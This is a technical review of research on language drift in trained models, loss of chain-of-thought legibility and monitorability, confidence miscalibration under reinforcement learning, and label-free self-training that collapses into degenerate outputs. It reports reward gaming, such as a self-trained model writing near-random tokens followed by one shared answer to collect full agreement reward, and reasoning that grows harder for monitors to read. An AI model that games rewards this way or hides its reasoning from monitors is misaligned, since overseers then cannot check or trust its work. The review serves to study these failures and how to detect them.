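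Lee and colleagues first tried to keep the messages in English by adding β log p_LM(message) to the reward, where p_LM is the probability that a separate language model gives to the message. This recovered much of the English score. But p_LM measures only how likely a sentence is as English, and a likely sentence can be about anything. "Democracy is a political system" could be the message for two elephants and a lion if both models used it that way.

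Their word counts show the same weakness, since the bonus restored the grammar but not much of the content. When a human translation contained the word "to", the first model's message also contained it 22% of the time without the bonus and 55% with it. For nouns, the figure rose only from 38% to 39%, and for adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%.

The second bonus, visual grounding, rewarded messages that let an image-search model find the picture the caption described. With both bonuses, the figure rose to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives, and Lee and colleagues no longer found swaps like "punk". Grounding without the language model raised the English score only slightly, to 14.2. The best combination used a language model trained on image captions and brought the score to 26.2, close to its starting value.

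Grounding works because the image-search model learned from human captions, so it adds information about what people use words to refer to. This suits words for things people can photograph. A model that writes about contract law would need some other link between its words and what they stand for.

### Retraining a student on a teacher's messages

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found a method that needs no pictures and no further human text. It starts with a pair of models, a sender and a receiver, that have already learned ordinary language. These are the students. Each round then goes as follows:

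1. Copy both students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task reward for a limited number of steps. This is where drift can begin.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for a set of inputs.
4. Train the student sender to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver on the task reward, so that it adjusts to the new messages.
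6. Start again from step 1 with the updated students.

The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. A learner who sees only a little of a language picks up its regular patterns more easily than its irregular ones, so the irregularities tend to die out as one generation teaches the next. Lu and colleagues limit the number of imitation steps to get a similar effect. In most rounds, a language model not used in the training assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

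They tested this on the same translation game, with a different training algorithm. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score roughly unchanged. They also tried training on the task and on human translations together. With little weight on the human translations, the German improved almost as much but the English drifted. More weight stopped the drift, but the German score was 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

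In a version of Lewis's game with 3,125 objects to describe, Lu and colleagues got the best results when step 2 was of moderate length. Imitation kept interrupting the teachers' progress if they trained too briefly, and the students imitated messages that had already drifted if the teachers trained too long.

The method also has to run for as long as training does, so developers who continually adapt a model would have to keep applying it. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English score began to fall steeply while the German score kept rising.

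In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, the same group (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) found weaknesses in both methods. Models trained with seeded iterated learning produced English that scored well, but they gave human translations a lower probability than models that had kept training on human text did, so they were worse models of how people write. The models that had kept training on human text did well until about 150,000 steps, when their English suddenly collapsed. Training the teachers on human text as well as on the task avoided the collapse and gave the best English score.

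### Using the same words for several tasks

Words may also keep their meanings if a model needs them for more than one purpose. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) prove this for a very simple game in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue", and an executor then pushes a button. The reward depends only on whether the button matches the shape. Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor sends the right message and θ_E the probability that the executor obeys it. If both learn from the reward and θ_I + θ_E < 1 at the start, the executor ends up always doing the opposite of what the message says.

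For example, suppose the executor obeys 70% of the time but the instructor is right only 20% of the time. The pair succeeds on 38% of rounds. If the executor always disobeyed, the pair would succeed on 80%, so training pushes the executor towards disobedience faster than it can correct the instructor.

Jacob and colleagues then add a second task in which the buttons' roles are reversed. It has its own instructor, which starts with the same habits as the first, but both tasks share one executor. Disobedience that helps in one task now does equal harm in the other, so at first the two tasks' effects on the executor cancel out. Each instructor adapts to an executor that mostly obeys, and learns to send the right message for its own task. As long as the executor starts out obeying more than half the time, the meanings never flip. They prove this only for models with a single adjustable number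 each.

They also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which the instructor picks from 500 commands written by human players. The commands could not change, so any drift had to be in how the executor interpreted them. After training, an executor told to build a swordsman sometimes built a spearman, which is slightly stronger under the game's rules. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all unit types, came to 2.98 for an executor trained with one instructor under one set of rules, and 1.98 for an executor shared by three instructors, each with its own rules.

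Jacob and colleagues also paired the executors with an instructor that imitated human players. The shared executor won 60.7% of its games and the other won 48.4%. This is weaker evidence about meaning, because the shared executor was better at the game. When paired with the instructors from their training, the two won 76.5% and 65.7%, so switching to the human-like instructor lowered their win rates by about the same amount.

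A general-purpose assistant uses the same words in many tasks, which may partly protect their meanings from drift, unless one kind of task comes to dominate its training.

### Reasoning text and the reward for correct answers

A reasoning model is in some ways both sender and receiver, because it writes out its working, often called a chain of thought, and then uses that text to produce an answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward usually depends only on the answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a preprint dated 2 October, Sullivan and Koller (2026) ask whether such training can by itself make the working drift away from human language.

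They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E_x [ D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here P is the distribution of what people would write in response to a prompt x, including both their reasoning and their answer, D is the KL divergence, and E_x is the average over prompts that people write. Nobody can compute P, so the definition is useful for proofs but not for measurements.

This formula puts the human distribution first, whereas the usual KL penalty puts the model first, so drift is large when a model hardly ever writes what people commonly write. Suppose a model uses a private code that people practically never use in a fraction c of its responses, and writes as people do in the rest. Its drift is about −ln(1 − c), which is 0.11 nats if c is 10% and 6.9 nats if c is 99.9%, and it grows without limit as c approaches 100%.

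Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about this quantity.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) permits unlimited drift.** A training run can be modelled as a series of checkpoints whose expected reward never goes down. For any starting model, some such series drifts arbitrarily far from ordinary language. The proof mixes the starting model with a policy that writes the least human-like text possible, then gives the right answer. Increasing that policy's share increases the drift without lowering the reward.

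Supervised fine-tuning limits drift from ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller assume that a model trained this way never gets worse at predicting its fixed examples of reasoning and answers. A model that stopped writing ordinary text would predict those examples badly, so under this assumption it can drift only a limited amount.

Raising the limit on drift always raises the maximum reward a policy can reach. The policy with the highest reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct, but people sometimes give other answers. By the formula, a policy that never gives those other answers has infinite drift.

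### How much the theorems establish

The first theorem shows only what can happen. Its proof uses a series of checkpoints that nobody would expect an actual training algorithm to follow, and the theorem does not include a KL penalty. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR allows drift but does not in itself cause it, and that a particular supervised fine-tuning run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

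The ceiling in the second theorem can also be extremely high, because it depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training examples. If a text has 100 tokens and each is ten times as likely in human language as in the examples, its ratio is 10^100. The theorem also assumes that the examples always come from the same distribution. In continual adaptation the examples often change, and if they include the model's own earlier outputs, they may drift along with the model.

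The third theorem has the most worrying conclusion, and it depends heavily on the definition. Suppose people and a model write exactly the same working for a sum and always reach the right result, but people copy that result wrongly onto the answer line 10% of the time. The model makes the same slips less often.

| Answers copied correctly by the model | Language drift (nats) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
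| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | infinite |

The theorem is true of this model, even though no word has changed its meaning and the working is identical to a person's. The model has only stopped making a human error. Limiting drift also loses very little reward here, since a limit of 0.37 nats still allows 99.9% of the maximum.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but maintain that this is still language drift. Their example is a problem that most people get wrong. If a model wrote the usual mistaken working and followed it with the right answer, the working would have to mean something new. That seems right for mistaken working, but it does not apply to slips in copying. The formula would also count it as drift if the model wrote correct working in plain English, because the mistaken working that people usually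 write would have become rare. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a change in language from a change in the content of the model's output.

Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally. They point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising this made the text more readable but harmed performance. They also note that mixing languages may not be real drift, since bilingual people do it too. In the translation game, by contrast, the two bonuses for ordinary English raised the German score from 24.5 to 27.9, and seeded iterated learning improved the German more than unrestricted training did. These translation results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best possible policy under each constraint. Actual training usually stops well short of that policy, and a constraint can lead it to a better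 one than it would otherwise have found.

### Thirty runs on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as assistants. These were Llama and Gemma models with about 1 billion parameters each and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems with written solutions, using RLVR and, separately, supervised fine-tuning on the solutions. They used five random seeds per method, for a total of 30 runs.

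The researchers could not measure drift directly, so they measured legibility. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through, and gave the part before each cut to three small assistant models, without the question. These models had to guess the answer the trained model had gone on to give, whether or not it was correct. The text counted as legible to them if they could guess that answer from only part of the reasoning.

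| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| The same, counting correct first answers | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility, RLVR minus supervised | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |

The last row gives the area between the two legibility curves across all cut-off points, so its figures are not percentages. RLVR made the reasoning text of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller found the same pattern when they compared checkpoints of similar accuracy (−0.28, −0.18 and +0.01).

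Sullivan and Koller explain Qwen's result by how the base models behaved. After answering a question, all three invented new questions and answered those too, and the scoring software took the last answer it found. Qwen's first answer was often right, so about 41 of the 59 percentage points it gained from RLVR could come from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma gave few correct answers before training and had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, and that it doesn't arise when training only has to bring out what the model can already do.

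This is plausible, but it rests on one exception among three models. Qwen is also the largest of them, was trained on different data and is far better at mathematics. The problems were harder for Gemma than for Llama, yet Gemma's working drifted less. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Gemma's few correct answers, which gave training little to reinforce. Training the same model on both easy and hard problems would be a more direct test.

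Some of the drift is visible in the text. One problem asks for the price of grooming a dog, which is $100 before a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by RLVR used "the cost of the dog" to mean the cost of the grooming. It wrote "The cost of the dog is $100" and later gave the total cost of the dog after the discount as $70, before correctly answering that the grooming cost $70. A person can still follow this, and supervised models' reasoning could be just as odd. For example, one Gemma model wrote that 10 − 15 = 5.

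Legibility to small models is itself a proxy for closeness to human language, and it could have fallen for other reasons. If RLVR taught a model to restate the facts of the problem before calculating, the decisive step would come later in the text, and the small models reading it would guess worse at each cut-off point even if the English were perfect. These readers may also have found the supervised models' reasoning easier to follow because they had already seen solutions in the GSM8K style. Sullivan and Koller trained only base models because later stages of training may have exposed other models to the test data, and the readers had been through those stages. If developers rewarded a model for legibility on this test, it could score well by stating its answer in the first line.

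Sullivan and Koller also had models trained with other seeds read each model's reasoning text. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by RLVR understood one another's reasoning less well than the supervised models did. They take this to mean that each run drifted in its own direction, so a model might be a poor monitor of another trained on the same data. The results fit this interpretation, but they would look much the same if RLVR had made the reasoning harder for any small model to follow.

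### Why training may stay close to ordinary language

Other research suggests that drift on this scale need not be typical. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with a small KL divergence from the base model. Base models learn mostly from human writing, so a solution close to the base model will usually be close to ordinary language. If this is right, the policy in the proof of the first theorem is one of the last that training would find.

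Sullivan and Koller regard the two results as compatible. When a base model can already solve a task, the nearest solution is to do so more reliably, and its language need not change. A new task forces the model to move further from its starting point, and the reward does not constrain its wording. But *RL's Razor* still suggests that, among the ways of solving a new task, training would favour those that leave the wording mostly unchanged. The wording would drift substantially only if the unusual language helped with the task, or if it changed for reasons unrelated to the reward.

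A preference for solutions close to the starting model is also less reassuring when the model keeps being updated, because each round may start from the latest checkpoint and small changes can add up.

Some evidence suggests that unusual language does help larger models. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found that leading reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages within otherwise sound reasoning, and that removing these passages considerably harms performance. The passages seem useful to the model although people cannot read them, much as "punk" was useful to the second translator. The small models' text in the 30 runs never became that hard to read, so the runs cannot show whether the same process produced both their unusual language and the illegible passages Jose found.

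Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that training can also reduce how much reasoning text reveals about the final output. Monitorability is how well a monitor can judge a model from its reasoning text. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6. Such a loss can occur even when the reasoning text is in fluent English, so a test of legibility could miss it.

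## How a model's confidence stops matching its accuracy

Users who cannot follow or check a model's working may judge its answers by how sure it seems. Confidence helps them if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Training can make the model's confidence less calibrated even while its answers improve.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence and compute

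ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose the coding assistant attaches a confidence to each of 1,000 edits. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 480 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.6, and 240 of those (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

An assistant that attached 0.72 to all 1,000 edits would have an ECE of zero, because 720 of them are right, but its confidence scores would not help users tell right edits from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right.

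*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources for a confidence figure. Token-based confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens it writes. Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes next to its answer, such as "80%". Consistency-based confidence is the share of several sampled answers that agree. A model can write "80%" after an answer to which it assigned a probability of 0.99. An update can change one of the three figures without changing the others.

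### How sharpening changes a probability

Suppose a model assigns 0.70 to one answer and 0.30 to the only alternative, and on questions like this the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. An update then has the effect of cubing both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. The likelier answer's probability rises to 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93, but that answer is still right only 70% of the time. A reader who takes 0.93 as the chance that the answer is right will expect 7% of such answers to be wrong, when 30% are. On these questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) has risen from 0 to 0.23.

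Rewarding correct answers encourages this sharpening. If the model samples its answer from the original probabilities, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. After sharpening, it is right 67% of the time, and it would be right 70% of the time if it always gave the likelier answer. A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones therefore favours sharpening until the likelier answer's probability reaches 1, although the model has learned nothing about which of its answers are wrong.

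Ma and colleagues make a similar argument in general form, stating that any policy with the highest possible accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof establishes a little less, since a policy that divides its probability among several correct responses is just as accurate. A probability near 1 is justified on a question the model has mastered, but the same certainty is harmful when it carries over to new questions that the model gets wrong.

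### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report gave an early public example, with two plots showing that the model was well calibrated before post-training and noticeably less so afterwards. Ma and colleagues measured the effect on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning switched off. They trained it on mathematics with GRPO, the group-based algorithm that Sahoo and Shenk also used, and rewarded only correct answers. Average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five mathematical benchmarks.

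| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Token-based confidence** | | |
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| **Verbalised confidence** | | |
| Accuracy | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The overconfidence error counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By the paper's formula it is part of the ECE and cannot exceed it, but in several places it does, so Ma and colleagues must have calculated it some other way, perhaps by averaging over the overconfident answers alone. They also define token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which would normally be far below 0.88 for a solution of several hundred tokens. If they used a per-token average instead, it does not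 estimate the chance that the answer is right, and the changes in the table are more informative than the levels.

For verbalised confidence, both errors fell, but ECE can fall through higher accuracy alone. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, which would have cut the ECE of a model that always wrote "95%" from 0.49 to 0.38. The AUROC fell to 0.532, so by the end of training the written number hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

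*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also found that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, and attributed this to rewards that do not penalise guessing. In these cases overconfidence is a side effect, but some methods use confidence itself as the proxy.

### Adapting a classifier by lowering its entropy

An image classifier that learned from clear photographs does worse on snowy or blurred ones, and nobody has labelled the new images. Its more confident predictions are still right more often than the others, so developers can try to improve it by making it more confident. This is the idea behind Tent, a method from 2020, which works as follows:

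1. Take a batch of the new images, without labels.
2. Use this batch to recompute the means and variances with which the network normalises its internal signals.
3. Predict a probability for each class of object, and average the entropy of these predictions over the batch.
4. Take one gradient step that lowers the average entropy, changing only the scale and shift settings of the normalisation layers.
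5. Repeat with the next batch, starting from the changed settings.

Accuracy typically rises at first and later falls, sometimes below where it started. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) investigated why. They adapted a classifier to images with added noise for up to 1,000 iterations, and its accuracy on other images with the same noise rose by 12.38%. When they removed from the adaptation data every image that the classifier had initially got right (45% of the total), accuracy still rose by 10.50%. When they removed every image whose true class was among the classifier's ten best guesses, it rose by 7.88%. The method can therefore improve accuracy without reinforcing predictions that are already correct.

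The proposed explanation concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent images. Lowering entropy pulls the embeddings of the new images into tighter clusters. At first these clusters stay close to the embeddings of training images of the same classes, so the network's existing rules for telling classes apart work better. Later the clusters drift away and accuracy falls. In runs of 50,000 iterations on three collections of corrupted images, clustering improved in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling, so tight clusters and confident predictions can occur in either phase. During the falling phase, the change in accuracy had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in the embeddings' distance from those of the training images. This correlation does not establish what causes the drift.

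RDumb, an earlier method with Press as lead author, restores the model's original weights every 1,000 iterations. Press and colleagues still described it as state of the art in 2024. Each reset discards useful adaptation along with harmful adaptation, and accuracy peaks at different points on different data, so any fixed interval is a compromise. A similar approach, restarting from the original model, worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments with refitted reward models.

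Press and colleagues also used adaptation to estimate accuracy without labels. They adapted a copy of the model and counted how many of 1,000 predictions changed, giving more weight to those that were confident at the start. Many changes suggest that the original predictions were poor. On 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75% on average. Every other method they tested had a larger error, including using the model's average confidence as the estimate.

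### Rewarding a language model for certainty

Language models can learn from their own confidence in much the same way. One reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's distribution π over possible next tokens is from the uniform distribution U. It is the KL divergence D(U ‖ π) averaged over the response's tokens, and it is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Another reward is the negative of the average entropy per token.

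In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems using such rewards and no labels. The table gives their accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
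| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the pattern as a gain until about step 20, then a decline. That fits the first row, but the results vary widely with the model and the reward. They argue that the method helps models with high initial entropy, such as base models, and harms instruction-tuned models, because instruction tuning (training to follow requests) lowers entropy. Blends of the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model mostly behaved in line with this argument.

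Much of the early gain in measured accuracy came from better formatting. Qwen2.5-3B began with 291 right answers on MATH500, but 31 were in the wrong format and did not count. At step 20 it had 289 right answers, all but one in the right format. Measured accuracy had therefore risen by about 6 points, although the number of right answers had barely changed. By step 40 that number had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in its own breakdown.)

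The models also used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps". For Qwen3-1.7B, these fell from 5.4% of words to 3.4% over 80 steps of self-certainty training. This can help at first. Before training, the same model found the right remainder for a polynomial division, −13x + 3, but kept expressing doubt about it until it ran out of space. After 80 steps with the token-entropy reward, its solution was short and expressed no doubt, but it added the x terms wrongly and gave −5x + 3. Readers could infer little from a "wait" in the early checkpoint's output, since it appeared even after correct work, and they can't take its absence from the later checkpoint's output as a sign that the model has checked anything.

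### Rewarding agreement with the majority

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) rewarded consistency instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer served as the label, and every solution that reached it received a reward of 1. Agreement between independent attempts is normally good evidence that an answer is right, because different mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong answer.

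On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy roughly matched that of a model trained on true answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped at the same moment. The collapsed model wrote near-random tokens followed by almost the same final answer whatever the question. All 32 solutions therefore agreed and earned full reward, but their agreement no longer gave any information about the problem.

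*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a milder form of this, in which a model worked through a problem correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer because that was the consensus answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Labels for 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop training. Using fixed majority answers from the original model kept training stable with similar accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably. They saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of a single mathematics competition, probably because the model soon gave a consistent answer to each one. When every solution to a problem earns the same reward, none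 is above average, so the update has nothing to reinforce.

Later work mostly confirms the rise and fall. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared many rewards of this type and found that all of them eventually failed, with the timing depending on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness. Training on small datasets again avoided this failure. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found one partial exception, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, which stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. Zhang and colleagues had seen this model improve steadily, but they stopped at step 80.

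### Why wrong votes can still help

The proof about a single question makes it hard to see why majority voting works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) suggests that it works because each update combines the effects of many questions. A question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. In the first batch of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson, Huang and Huang examined 76 whose majority answer was wrong, and estimated that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

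On this account, the effect of errors depends on whether they push in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels and comparing the resulting update with the correct one, using a corrected cosine that is 1 for the same direction and 0 for an unrelated one. Corrupting 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Corrupting the same share by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long right ones reduced it to 0.29. Majority voting scored 0.997. A self-certainty reward scored lower, at 0.90, because a preference for confident answers pushes the same way on every question.

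Errors in the same direction add up, as aligned updates do. This fits the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, where the model gave one answer to every question, an error that all questions share. But Wilson and colleagues report results only up to step 20, long before a collapse on that scale. Over the nine steps they tracked, errors were already accumulating slightly faster than random errors would.

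Even in this short run, confidence and accuracy diverged with majority voting. The gap between average agreement with the majority and the share of correct answers grew from 9 to 15 points, while with true labels it stayed at 9 to 10. Single-answer accuracy on MATH500 rose by 23.7 points with majority voting, nearly as much as the 26.2 points with true labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with true labels. Sharpening would produce this pattern, because it makes a model give its most common answer more often without changing which answer that is.

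### Recalibration and calibration rewards

The simplest repair is to correct the model's output probabilities without changing the model itself. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, with T chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. In the example of the cubed probabilities, T = 3 turns 0.93 back into 0.70.

Temperature scaling cannot restore a distinction that training has removed. If an update gives nearly every answer a confidence of 0.99, the best correction is to replace 0.99 with the average accuracy, which is calibrated but useless for choosing between answers. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from the token statistics of their GRPO model. This reduced the overconfidence error from 0.362 to 0.222, but the ECE rose slightly, from 0.248 to 0.271, and the AUROC fell from 0.749 to 0.575. They conclude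 that correction after training is not enough, though they tested only this kind of correction.

Another approach is to reward calibration during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* has the model write a confidence q with each answer and uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². For p = 0.7, writing 0.70 earns 0.49 on average and writing 0.99 earns 0.41. Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

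The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* requires a bounded penalty because an unbounded one can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no bound, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, this reward gave verbalised confidence an ECE of 0.139, compared with 0.372 under GRPO, but accuracy was about a point lower, at 56.5%. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because training that makes right answers more probable also tends to raise confidence. Their own method applies the reward for correctness only to the solution tokens and a separate reward for calibration only to the confidence tokens. It reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. These results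 all come from short training runs on one model.

Calibration rewards can also fail when a model writes too narrow a range of confidence values. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models tend to have a narrow range before training, and it stays narrow afterwards because a reward can reinforce only what the model writes. The paper recommends first fine-tuning the model on examples with a wide range of well-calibrated values.

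Later updates can undo any of these repairs. Suppose the developers of the coding assistant correct its probabilities with T = 3, and the next update raises the 0.93 to 0.98 without changing the accuracy. The same correction now gives 0.79 for answers that are right 70% of the time. After each update, the developers need to measure accuracy again at each level of confidence, separately for each kind of task and each kind of confidence that users see. They also need to check that right answers still get higher confidence than wrong ones. If they run the old and new checkpoints on the same fresh, labelled questions, they won't mistake a change in the questions for a change in the model.

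Estimating an accuracy near 70% to within 5 points takes about 320 labelled answers. With a new checkpoint every five hours, repeating the estimate for each one takes roughly 1,500 labelled answers a day for each level of confidence.

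## Detecting change by monitoring the output distribution

Developers who update a model several times a day cannot label enough answers to check everything it does. They can, however, compare the outputs of two checkpoints on the same prompts without any labels. They can't tell from this comparison whether the new outputs are better or worse, but they can see where the model has changed, and therefore where labels would be most useful.

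For the coding assistant, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose a reference checkpoint that people have tested thoroughly, and keep a copy of its weights.
2. Collect a set of probe prompts covering each type of request, and keep them out of training.
3. For each probe, sample outputs from the new checkpoint and average ln [π_new(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. This estimates the KL divergence D(π_new ‖ π_ref).
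4. Set a tolerance. A reasonable starting point is the distance that earlier updates covered when careful testing found nothing wrong with them.
5. Decide in advance what happens when a checkpoint exceeds the tolerance. The developers might hold the release, read the outputs that changed most, run labelled tests on that type of request, and go back to an earlier checkpoint if they find a fault.

Computing the divergence in both directions is worthwhile. If the reference warns about an edit 70% of the time and the new checkpoint never does, D(π_new ‖ π_ref) is only 1.2 nats, while D(π_ref ‖ π_new) is infinite. The second is therefore better for detecting behaviour that has disappeared.

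### A fixed reference

As with a KL penalty, the reference must not move with every update, or small changes in the same direction will add up unnoticed. If each update moves the distribution 0.01 nats in the same direction and the tolerance is 0.05 nats, comparing with the previous checkpoint never raises an alarm, while comparing with a fixed reference raises one at the third update, when the distance reaches 0.09 nats. The distance from the previous checkpoint still helps identify which update caused a sudden change.

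After a large improvement, the developers will want a new reference, because otherwise every later checkpoint will set off the alarm. They should test the new reference as thoroughly as they tested the first. They should also keep the old one, since a series of accepted references can drift just as a series of checkpoints can.

A fixed set of prompts becomes outdated as people find new uses for the assistant. But developers who have kept the reference model, not just its old outputs, can add new prompts at any time and run both it and the current model on them.

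### Three small models trained on one task after another

*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) tried this kind of monitoring on three models small enough for a laptop: Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with 1 billion each. Each model learned three tasks in turn, from 500 examples per task: classifying central-bank statements by their attitude to interest rates, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. The models were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones.

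After each task, Paula and colleagues tested the model on all three tasks. They also ran it on a fixed reference set and compared its distribution over the first token of its answer with the original model's. They recorded the KL divergence, the entropy and the margin, which is the log-probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. The table gives averages over three random seeds. The original models' accuracies were calculated from the gains the paper reports.

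| Model and latest task | KL from original (nats) | Change in entropy | Change in margin | Average accuracy, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Central-bank statements | 3.02 | +0.57 | −6.48 | 52% |
| Science | 3.68 | +0.84 | −7.67 | 44% |
| Arithmetic | 8.02 | +1.54 | −7.80 | 32% |
| Qwen, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| Central-bank statements | 0.47 | −0.30 | −0.17 | 52% |
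| Science | 0.37 | −0.41 | −0.06 | 61% |
| Arithmetic | 3.27 | −0.16 | −0.54 | 59% |
| Llama, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43% |
| Central-bank statements | 0.49 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 54% |
| Science | 0.66 | −0.91 | +0.26 | 58% |
| Arithmetic | 3.80 | −0.43 | +0.14 | 49% |

Training on arithmetic increased divergence the most for every model, even when Paula and colleagues reversed the order and taught arithmetic first. In the original order, it also made all three models worse at arithmetic, by 11 to 21 percentage points. Perhaps the models stopped writing out their working because the training answers were bare numbers. If so, part of the increase in divergence reflects a change of format, because answers that used to start with a word would now start with a digit.

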